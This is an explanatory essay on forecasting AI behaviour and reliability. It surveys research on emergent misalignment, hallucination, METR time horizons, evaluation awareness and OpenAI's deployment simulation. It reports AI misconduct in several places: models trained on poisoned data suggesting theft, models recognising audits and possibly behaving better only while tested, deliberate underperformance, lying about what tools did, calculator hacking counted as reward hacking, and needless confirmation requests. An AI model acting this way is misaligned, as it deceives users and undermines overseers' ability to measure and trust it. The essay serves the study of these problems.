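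A better theory would apply to more systems than a count would, but it would still have to specify what it predicts. Li and colleagues' method predicts which questions will draw evil answers only because the researchers chose to score answers for evil. Evans's team has since found another surprising behavior that such a score could easily miss. They trained a model on about 200 examples of bird names that were common in the 19th century but are no longer used. The model began to behave as if it lived in that century. When asked for a recent invention, it might name the electric telegraph, and it also expressed some of the period's views about women. Evans told 80,000 Hours that the team found this by accident too, and that it happens with some models but not others.

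Knowing about a behaviour can make its next form harder to find. Developers can reduce emergent misalignment by mixing the harmful examples with a larger amount of good data, and the model then passes ordinary tests. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested models trained on such a mixture by placing questions in contexts that resembled the original coding examples. Evans says that the bad behaviour returns in such contexts. In another experiment, his team trained a model on recipes that were safe, except for those with fish or seafood, which included something poisonous. When asked how to make money quickly, the model suggested freelancing, but when asked how to do so in the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. Even a tester who knew about emergent misalignment could have missed this behaviour without asking a question related to the sea.

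Evans thinks researchers are probably getting better at predicting such effects because they have more examples and better tools for looking inside models. But he adds that models are also becoming more capable and finding cleverer unintended ways to do tasks. A developer can reasonably expect the next model to have some unforeseen habit without knowing what it will be.

Past surprises are most useful for finding similar ones. Once OpenAI knew that "goblin" had become a verbal tic, it searched GPT-5.5's training data and found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had become tics too, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

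## Systems that are unreliable in well-understood ways

People can understand a system's failures well even when it fails often. A theory may explain why a system makes a certain kind of error, such as a language model inventing facts. A known cause may show which requests are most likely to fail, such as those asking a language model to handle unusual text. Researchers may also have measured how success falls as tasks get harder without knowing why, as they have for language models on long software tasks.

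### Why language models invent facts

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a language model presents as fact. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in autumn. Someone who understood why models hallucinate could have predicted that it would get the date wrong, but not which dates it would give.

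Developers train a language model in two main stages. Pretraining teaches it the patterns of a huge body of text and produces a base model, which post-training then turns into an assistant. Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-trained base model will produce falsehoods even if its training text contains none. Their proof shows that writing only true statements is at least as hard as recognising them:

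1. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the same source as the training text, and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. The test-taker has to say which are true.
2. A base model can take this test, because it gives a probability to every statement it might write. If there are E plausible falsehoods, we count the model as accepting a statement when it gives that statement a probability above 1/E.
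3. If the model accepts a tenth of the falsehoods, it must write falsehoods at least a tenth of the time, because it gives each of them a probability above 1/E.
4. Suppose the model also rejects a tenth of the true text. If it is well calibrated, a tenth of its own output also falls below the threshold. Little of that output can be true, because true statements are far fewer than falsehoods and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/E. The rest must be false.

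Adding the two sources of falsehood gives the bound:

error rate ≥ 2 × (share of the test the model gets wrong) − V/E − δ

V is the number of true statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is at the threshold. Pretraining tends to keep δ small because a model with a large δ could improve its training score just by rescaling some of its probabilities.

No pattern connects people to their dates of birth, so a model can only guess a birthday that never appeared in its training text. To estimate how often it will have to guess, Kalai and colleagues use a method that Alan Turing devised. Suppose a birdwatcher has seen 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species seen so far. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. In the same way, the share of birthday statements that appear only once in the training text estimates how often a question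 will be about someone whose birthday isn't in the text. The model may well have memorised the birthdays that appear once, so those aren't necessarily the ones it gets wrong.

Suppose the training text contains 100 million birthday statements, and 20 million of them are each the only mention of someone's birthday. The estimate is then 20%. The bound subtracts 0.5 percentage points because there are only 364 wrong dates for each person, and another 1.5 points to allow for chance in the sample. A perfectly calibrated base model will therefore get at least 18% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues also show that some calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 20.1%, so the bound could not be much higher. With only a million statements, the allowance for chance would be much larger and the bound would fall to about 8%.

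The result assumes that the facts have no pattern, that each can be worded in only one way, and that the training text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues expect more hallucinations when facts have several wordings or the text contains mistakes. They also assume that questions come up in the same proportions as in the training text, and expect more errors if they don't. But there would probably be fewer errors if users asked mostly about famous people, because models rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong.

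Whether a statement counts as a hallucination also depends on how the theory defines a fact. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version defined a fact as anything the source of the training text could contain. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it produced a true statement that Wikipedia lacks. The 2025 version avoids this by separating valid statements from errors.

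### What later training and search change

The bound does not apply to a finished assistant, because post-training can make a model less calibrated and more likely to say "I don't know". A program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and declined all others would never hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable for every language model.

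"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes the persistence of hallucination to the way developers test models. Of the ten popular benchmarks it examines, nine give no credit for "I don't know". A model that guesses someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, but it earns nothing by admitting that it doesn't know. If developers choose and train models to score well on such tests, they reward guessing.

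Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold, t, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model that is 70% confident would lose two points on average by answering, so it scores better by responding "I don't know". A model that is 95% confident would gain half a point on average by answering.

Search tools reduce hallucinations because a model can look up facts missing from its training text. But when a search finds nothing, the usual scoring still rewards guessing. The theory is therefore better at explaining why models invent facts, and which kinds they are most likely to invent, than at predicting how often a particular assistant will do so.

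### When the right answer is unusual text

Other research identifies a cause that varies from one request to the next. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is probable text, even on tasks with a fixed rule, where probability should make no difference. They also expected better performance on common tasks and probable inputs.

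Tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks supported these predictions. GPT-4 correctly decoded messages in a simple cipher 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sequence of words and 13% of the time when it was an improbable one, even though the decoding rule was the same.

Knowing this cause helps a forecaster only moderately. Suppose half of the messages have probable answers and half do not, so that GPT-4 decodes 32% overall. A forecaster who knows only this average has an expected Brier score of 0.218. One who also knows whether each message's answer is probable has an expected score of 0.182, with an AUROC of about 0.72. This forecaster can be fairly sure that GPT-4 will fail on an improbable answer, but the forecast for a probable one is little better than chance. An operator who accepted only the probable answers would still get errors nearly half the time.

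The user may also be unable to apply the pattern, because judging how probable an answer is can require knowing the answer. Someone decoding a list of serial numbers knows that the results will be unusual text, but a person with an anonymous note to decode does not know what it will contain.

The effect persisted through at least one major change in how models work. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated the investigation with OpenAI's reasoning model o1. o1 did better than earlier models but was still more accurate when the task or example was probable, and it used fewer reasoning tokens in those cases. All three models are now old, so these results are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size in today's models.

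### A curve for long tasks

METR, a research non-profit, measures how an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. It introduced the method in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and bases each task's length on how long the successful ones take. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

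The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people timed on these tasks lack the background knowledge of someone already working on the project, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours' work for a new hire.

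METR normally runs an agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve for probabilities, to the results. The curve has the formula

ln[p / (1 − p)] = β × log₂(h / t)

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%. Halving the task's length adds β to the right-hand side, and doubling it subtracts β.

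Two points are enough to draw the curve. When GPT-5 came out, tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform* that METR put its 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes. The 50% horizon is about 5.5 times as long, or 2.45 doublings. At 80% success, the log-odds of success are ln 4, or 1.39, so β is 1.39 / 2.45, or about 0.565.

| Time the task takes a skilled person | Success on METR's curve | Success with a constant risk per minute |
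|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 80% | 88% |
| 1 hour 9 minutes (half the horizon) | 64% | 71% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes (the horizon) | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours 34 minutes (double the horizon) | 36% | 25% |

The last column shows what would happen if the agent had the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of the task. METR's curve is flatter, with GPT-5 failing more of the short tasks and completing more of the long ones than a constant risk would imply. This suggests that length is only part of what makes a task hard for it.

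Because the curve is flat, a high success rate requires much shorter tasks. If the formula held at the extremes, GPT-5 would reach 99% success only on tasks that take a person about 29 seconds. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

Horizons have grown quickly since then. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. If the curve for a model with a 27-hour horizon were as steep as GPT-5's, its 80% horizon would be about five hours and its 99% horizon about six minutes. The steepness may differ, since METR's original method fits a separate value for each model. But *On the estimation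 and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) finds that a single shared value predicts results better in nearly all its comparisons.

### Where the curve is uncertain

METR assumes in its curve that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder by the same amount. Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian tested this on 228 METR tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated from the data how difficulty rises with length, and found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Outside that range, it rises much as METR assumes.

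With GPT-5's steepness, METR's formula predicts that a model that completes 75% of two-minute tasks will complete only 25% of half-hour tasks. Nguyen and Fithian's results imply a much smaller drop. They also imply that growth in a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is a smaller achievement than growth from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their method predicts held-out results better than METR's does.

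The human times are uncertain too. People made about four attempts at a typical task, and for 29% of the tasks METR had no valid measured time and used an expert's estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. GPT-5's success rate on tasks that actually take a person 2 hours 17 minutes could then be anywhere from about 34% to 66%. The rate at which horizons double is much more certain, and changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

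Time horizons become harder to measure when a model can do nearly all the tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) cites METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was then using.

### One task and one run

Even a perfectly measured curve of success rate against task length describes groups of tasks, and may be little help in predicting the result on any one of them. In METR's tests on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

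For a typical task in this group, the curve gives a forecast close to 50%, with an expected Brier score of 0.25. Suppose GPT-5 succeeds half the time on each of the tasks with mixed results. A forecast based on GPT-5's record on each task would then score 0.083, because only the tasks with mixed results would remain uncertain. The curve is right about the group's average, but it doesn't show whether a particular task is one that GPT-5 always completes or one that it always fails.

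The mixture also limits how much retrying helps. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed 87.5% of the time. On this group of tasks the figure would be about 62.5%, because GPT-5 always fails a third of them.

Even with a complete record of past results, no one could be sure how a new run would go on a task that the system sometimes completes and sometimes fails. Early monitors did little better than chance at telling good runs from bad ones on the same task.

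### How long the understanding lasts

A new model can eliminate a well-known weakness. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered two or three. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta's assistant did no better, with answers as high as seven. These errors occur partly because models process text in chunks, such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", rather than letter by letter.

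DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same developer, counts letters reliably by spelling out the word and checking one letter at a time. R1 also reads text in chunks, so the original explanation still holds, but reasoning lets it work around the problem. Someone who had learned only that "language models can't count letters" would have been wrong about R1. Better vision could likewise remove the visual errors that Kelly and colleagues found with the easy questions of Humanity's First Exam.

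A measured curve goes out of date even if its shape does not change. Kinniment and colleagues report that horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, and if the curve stays as steep as GPT-5's, the best model in a year would succeed about 87% of the time on a task that today's best model completes half the time. A user who still relied on the old curve would hand far too many tasks to a person.

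The curve also changes with the operating conditions. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5.5's 50% horizon was only about three minutes when it had to answer questions without first writing out its reasoning. The questions differed from METR's software tasks, so the missing reasoning may not explain the whole gap, but predictions from the software curve would be badly wrong for this kind of use.

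METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other kinds of work, such as self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, often with weaker data. Time horizons grew exponentially in these areas too, but their lengths differed. METR expects the horizons for all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

Much of this work is also messier than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and a program to score the result. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their measured performance dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. In the latest tests, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The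 models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

Tests on everyday office work gave similar results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of the models, including the two that rank highest on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

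Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares 80% horizons estimated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal use of AI. The METR-based horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough, because Naam inferred the METR-based figures from the models' scores on Epoch's index and the companies were measuring different work. If a curve as steep as GPT-5's overstated the horizon by a factor of 33, the model would complete only about 19% of the tasks for which the curve predicted an 80% success rate.

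### When users do not know the pattern

Knowing how a system fails makes it safer only if that knowledge reaches someone who can act on it. Suppose two assistants each answer 100 questions about birthdays, 80 about famous people and 20 about obscure ones. Assistant A gets every famous birthday right and every obscure one wrong. Assistant B also makes 20 errors, but they are spread randomly across the 100 questions. A user has time to check 20 answers.

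A user who knows that A's errors are all in its answers about obscure people can check those answers and leave no errors. A user who doesn't know this and checks 20 answers at random will find about four errors and miss about 16. About 16 errors also remain in B's answers after 20 are checked, whatever the user knows, so A is safer than B only for a user who knows A's pattern.

A may even be more dangerous, because people often test an assistant with questions they can already answer. If they asked for the birthdays of ten famous people, A would get them all right, while B would make at least one mistake 89% of the time. Users would learn to be careful with B but would have good reason to trust A when they went on to ask about someone obscure.

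People can misunderstand a pattern even after it is published. Newsroom America cites *MIT Technology Review*'s view that people often misinterpreted METR's original chart because its measures are complex. METR has to explain that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. Someone who hears only the headline figure may not realise that it describes a 50% chance of success. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* calls the 80% horizon more useful for deciding how much work to hand over without review, though a system still fails one in five tasks of that length.

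A company that knows about A's weakness could protect users who don't by sending questions about obscure people to a search tool or a human researcher. The company would need a way to recognise those questions, such as checking whether the person has an encyclopedia entry. Relying on the model to recognise them is riskier. For example, DeepSeek-V3 gave three invented birthdays for Kalai after being told to answer only if it knew.

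## What capability evaluations show

A model that answers 88 of 100 test questions correctly scores 88%. People use such scores as evidence that the model succeeds at this rate on these questions, that it will succeed at a similar rate in everyday use, and that a later model will reach some higher level. The first claim is a measurement of the model's reliability under test conditions, and the main doubt about it is how much chance affected the score, since the number of questions is limited. The other two are predictions, which require assumptions beyond the score.

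Some safety commitments already depend on these predictions. Under an if-then commitment, a developer promises to take certain precautions if a model's capabilities pass a threshold, so the promise depends on an evaluation that can detect when this happens. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, argues in a call for research proposals that capability evaluations are not on course to meet this need. It defines an evaluation as the whole process of measurement, including the tasks, test conditions and grading. A change in any of these can change the score even if the model stays the same.

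### From the test to everyday use

Estimating a model's success rate in use from its test score relies on four assumptions. The test's tasks must resemble the users' tasks in kind and proportion. The testers must prompt and equip the model about as well as its users will. The answers must not have leaked into the model's training text. The model must behave the same way whether or not it recognises that it is being tested.

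Suppose a model completes 95% of short tasks and 60% of long ones. If 80% of the tasks in a test are short, the model scores 88%. In an office where 70% of the tasks are long, the same model would complete about 70% of them overall. An office that knows its mix of tasks can correct for the difference, but only if the testers publish separate results for short and long tasks.

How much effort testers should put into prompting depends on what they want to predict. A company that wants to know what its staff will get from a model needs tests that use ordinary prompting. A regulator who wants to know the most a model could do needs testers to elicit the model's best performance, because too little effort can make a dangerous model look safe.

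Differences in test set-up can also affect comparisons between models. On Anthropic's internal index of general capability, its own Claude Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4, according to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal set-up and the OpenAI model in the public one, which may account for some of the three-point gap.

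Leaked answers make a model look better than it is. If a model has memorised the answers to a fifth of the questions and can solve 60% of the rest, it scores 68%, but it would score 60% on new questions. Testers can avoid leaks by writing new questions or keeping old ones secret, but a model may still recognise secret questions as a test.

### When a model recognises a test

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) measured how easily a model can tell tests from real use. They collected records of GPT-5.2 at work and asked a fresh copy of the model where each record came from. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the records from every group of conventional tests, including tests OpenAI had never published, but only 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. The clues were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions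 or a request for a file called solution.py. In many of the real conversations it mislabelled, users were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

A model that can recognize a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested. The researchers therefore also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Such statements appeared in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from alignment tests, depending on the group of tests, and in 0.018% of samples from real use. Reasoning about oversight in some form appeared in 62% to 76% of the alignment samples and 0.12% of those from real use. In capability tests, no samples contained statements about being in an alignment test, but reasoning about oversight was still at least seven times as common as in real use.

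Evaluation awareness is a bigger problem for tests of conduct than for tests of skill. A model can pass a test of honesty by recognising it and being honest only until it ends, but a model that recognises a maths exam still has to do the maths to pass. It could, however, deliberately do badly on the exam.

Anthropic's recent safety audits are hard to interpret because a model may recognize that it is being tested. According to 机器之心, four Claude models that entered the later stages of training together received misalignment scores of 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67, in order from the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to the strongest, Fable 5.2. Lower scores are better, but Fable 5.2 also showed the most evaluation awareness, so its score may reflect its ability to recognize an audit rather than better behavior.

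### Replaying old conversations

Williams and colleagues try to avoid both unrepresentative tasks and obvious tests by starting from what real users have already asked. Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and remove identifying details. Keep each conversation up to one of the user's messages and delete everything after it.
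2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before, and add them to the list of known ones.
4. Count how often each kind on the list appears. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, count the same behaviours in real conversations and compare.

The researchers applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, in the versions that reason before answering. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or claiming to be working in the background. The sample left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who had not agreed to share their data, so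 the rates may not apply to them.

*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's own summary, reports that GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations.

### Forecasting the direction of change

The simplest question for a developer is whether a new model will misbehave in a given way more or less often than its predecessor. OpenAI's usual safety tests use "challenging prompts", which are real requests that made earlier models misbehave. Models fail on these far more often than in ordinary use. GPT-5.1, for example, produced hateful content in response to 15.9% of the relevant challenging prompts, but in 0.038% of its replies to users.

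The rate of unsafe answers on challenging prompts can also move in the opposite direction from the rate in real use. When GPT-5.1 succeeded GPT-5, unsafe answers about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the challenging prompts but fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies in real use, and the simulation correctly showed a fall.

Williams and colleagues compared how well the simulation and the challenging prompts predicted changes in the rate of harmful content from one model to the next. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 of 13 (54%).

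These percentages make the simulation's advantage look larger than it is. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were on extremism, where no model gave any unsafe answers, so the test didn't indicate a direction of change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7. The percentages also cover only rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and a developer can't know before release which rates those will be. Across all 27 cases, including those with small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16.

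### Forecasting the rate

Deployment simulation also forecasts how often each misbehaviour will occur. Across all the releases, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, that means a forecast of about 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

But a much simpler forecast, that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one, did about as well. The researchers had preregistered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat this naive forecast for GPT-5.4, and the results did not support it. The simulation was better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average loss was slightly worse. The table shows five of the behaviours, in cases per 100,000 replies.

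| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's rate (the naive forecast) | Simulation's forecast | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about what its tools had done | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation was closer than the naive forecast on only three of the nine behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of less than 1.5, but on eight of the 11 that changed more. The naive forecast can never predict a change, because it assumes that last year's rate will continue. A developer could reasonably start from last year's rate and investigate when the simulation's forecast differs greatly from it.

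The average also depends heavily on a few rows. The simulation's success with lying about tools almost exactly offsets its failure with invented facts. Without the calculator hacking row, the two methods would have had nearly the same average.

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are also forecasts only in a qualified sense. The researchers filed a first set on 6 March 2026, before the model's release, but it showed no advantage over the naive forecast either. They then improved the simulation and filed a second set on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. Later they found that they had entered GPT-5.2's rate of invented facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which had made the naive forecast look worse than it was. They also corrected a mistake in the forecasts based on challenging prompts. After the corrections, the simulation beat the forecasts based on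 challenging prompts on six of nine behaviours, but the researchers do not call this result confirmed because they had already seen the outcomes.

The same AI grader, a version of GPT-5, judged both the simulated replies and the real ones. If it misses some kind of deception, it will miss it in both, so the forecast will appear accurate and none of these comparisons will reveal the error. The grader also relies on the model's written reasoning to detect some forms of dishonesty, so it would miss more of them if future models reasoned less openly.

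### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 repeatedly used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, which no earlier model in the study had done. A user could easily think the model had looked up the result. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking and classes it as reward hacking. Its rate in GPT-5.1 was the highest of any misaligned behaviour in the study.

OpenAI had no test for calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out because nobody had thought of it. Williams and colleagues later simulated the release using conversations with GPT-5, and an automated auditor looking for unfamiliar misbehaviour found calculator hacking. The old conversations contained no examples of it to copy, but they did contain the kind of request that triggered it.

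This is encouraging because most forecasts cover only outcomes that someone has already imagined. A developer who replays enough ordinary conversations may find a new behaviour without first guessing what it will be. However, the evidence comes from a single, fairly common behaviour, and the researchers ran the audit after the fact.

An audit of about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 found no new kind of misbehaviour. The researchers conclude that any new kind occurs at most about 3 times in 100,000 conversations. At that rate, the sample would contain about 20 cases on average, and the chance of it containing fewer than ten would be about 0.5%. Their conclusion assumes that the auditor notices anything that appears at least ten times. Its one success, in detecting calculator hacking, is not enough to establish this.

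The simulation then badly underestimated the same behaviour in GPT-5.4. It forecast calculator hacking in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The forecast implied a sharp fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate more than tripled. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

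### Where the errors came from

A simulation can go wrong because its conversations are out of date or because its simulated surroundings differ from the real ones. To separate these causes, the researchers also used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations. Any difference between this replay and GPT-5.4's real behaviour must come from the surroundings or from chance, since the model and the conversations are the same. Comparing this replay with the replay of GPT-5.2's conversations shows the effect of using older conversations.

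The surroundings caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With perfectly realistic surroundings, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main fault was in their software for generating replies, which differed from the software that serves ChatGPT users. They have since fixed this.

Older conversations mattered less but may still have hurt the forecasts. The rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Some of that variation may reflect OpenAI's changes to the models' instructions. The researchers had sampled conversations from a longer period, and they suggest using only the most recent ones.

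Tool use is harder to test because an agent that edits files or sends messages may take hundreds of actions, each of which depends on the state of other systems. Letting an unreleased model act on the real systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using Codex, the company's coding agent.

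A third model tested how realistic the simulated records were by trying to pick the real record from pairs containing one real and one simulated. With a basic simulator, it chose the simulated record only 11.6% of the time. The figure rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. This shows that the records look real to one model. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own Codex work in simulation, its rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones, which is more direct evidence of realism.

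### Simulation with public conversations

Outside researchers cannot normally see ChatGPT users' conversations, so OpenAI also tested whether public conversations could be used to forecast model misbehavior. WildChat is a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to share in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The average forecast from WildChat was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. Forecasts from WildChat correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in 64% of comparisons.

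A companion post by Sheahan and Carroll (2026), *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, reports that WildChat would have revealed GPT-5.1's calculator hacking, at a rate similar to the real one. But the errors were about 37 times as large for the six behaviours most closely tied to agents and tools as for the rest. Most WildChat conversations are short (about two-thirds of the sample have at most two user messages), so they contain little of the long, tool-heavy work in which such behaviour tends to occur.

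Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from four companies. Their ranking matched one from Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool that puts models into invented high-stakes situations, on 53 of 55 pairs of models. Both methods may have measured something general about how safe a model is. Sheahan and Carroll raise the more cautious possibility that ordinary faults such as hallucination account for much of Petri's overall score. In that case, the agreement would be weak evidence of how models behave when the stakes are high.

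Neither kind of conversation helps much with rare failures. OpenAI does not expect the simulation to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages, and finding such failures takes a deliberate search. Old conversations also cannot show what users will ask once a model gains an ability earlier models lacked.

### Sudden abilities and smooth averages

A model that does not exist yet has no replies to study, so forecasters have to extend a trend from earlier models. Researchers have long disagreed about how well this works for individual abilities.

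In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues, most of them at Google, used the term "emergent abilities" for abilities that are absent in smaller language models, present in larger ones, and impossible to predict by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford University argued that many of these apparent jumps in ability came from the way researchers scored the answers.

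Suppose a model has to work out a ten-digit number, and its errors on different digits are independent. If it has an 80% chance of getting each digit right, it gets the whole number right 11% of the time. This rises to 35% when its accuracy per digit is 90%, and to 90% when its accuracy per digit is 99%. Progress that looks steady when researchers give credit for each digit can therefore look like a sudden new ability when they accept only perfect answers.

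Scoring each digit separately may give early warning of the jump, but the jump still matters. Someone making a bank transfer needs every digit of the account number, so for them the model goes from useless to useful in a short time. A forecaster can also use the smoother measure only if someone has recorded it.

Averages over many abilities are smoother still. If a benchmark covers 100 skills and each appears suddenly at a different time, the overall score will rise gradually. A forecaster could then predict that about ten more skills will appear next year without knowing which ones. That forecast is enough for planning a budget, but a safety team could not use it to tell whether the next model will have a particular dangerous ability.

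Forecasters can test their methods by hiding the newest results and predicting them from older ones. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* to test six methods of predicting agents' benchmark scores. Some methods predict a score directly from a model's release date or the computing power used to train it. Others first predict a general measure of ability and then convert that into a score for the task. A method that passes such a test can still fail when past trends change.

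### How past forecasts turned out

Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low. *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. The people who underestimated progress the most were the general public and superforecasters, a group with the best records at predicting world events. AI experts came closer but still expected progress to be too slow, and only the leaders of AI companies were somewhat too optimistic. Todd suggests that when these leaders said something would happen in six months, a good guess was six to 18 months.

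In March 2025, Todd argued that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking, by 2030. Many readers accused him of believing company hype, but his projections of existing trends to the end of 2026 also turned out to be too low.

Some forecasts underestimated progress, but *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, overestimated it. The scenario described a very rapid advance toward superhuman AI. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who both helped write the scenario, later raised the figure to about 75%. At that pace, a year's progress in the scenario takes 16 months.

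These comparisons are weaker evidence about forecasting skill than the number of forecasters suggests, because all the forecasters were predicting the same period of about 18 months. A single unexpected acceleration in progress during that period would make every cautious forecast wrong. Someone who now raises all their forecasts to correct for past caution would be just as wrong if progress slowed.

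### Choosing a trend to extend

Several trends have changed speed. One is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) published the company's losses since GPT-3.5 and argued that developers should use this measure to compare models and agree on safety limits. Pachocki favours it partly because it sums up broad ability in one number and may give warning of abilities that nobody has tested yet.

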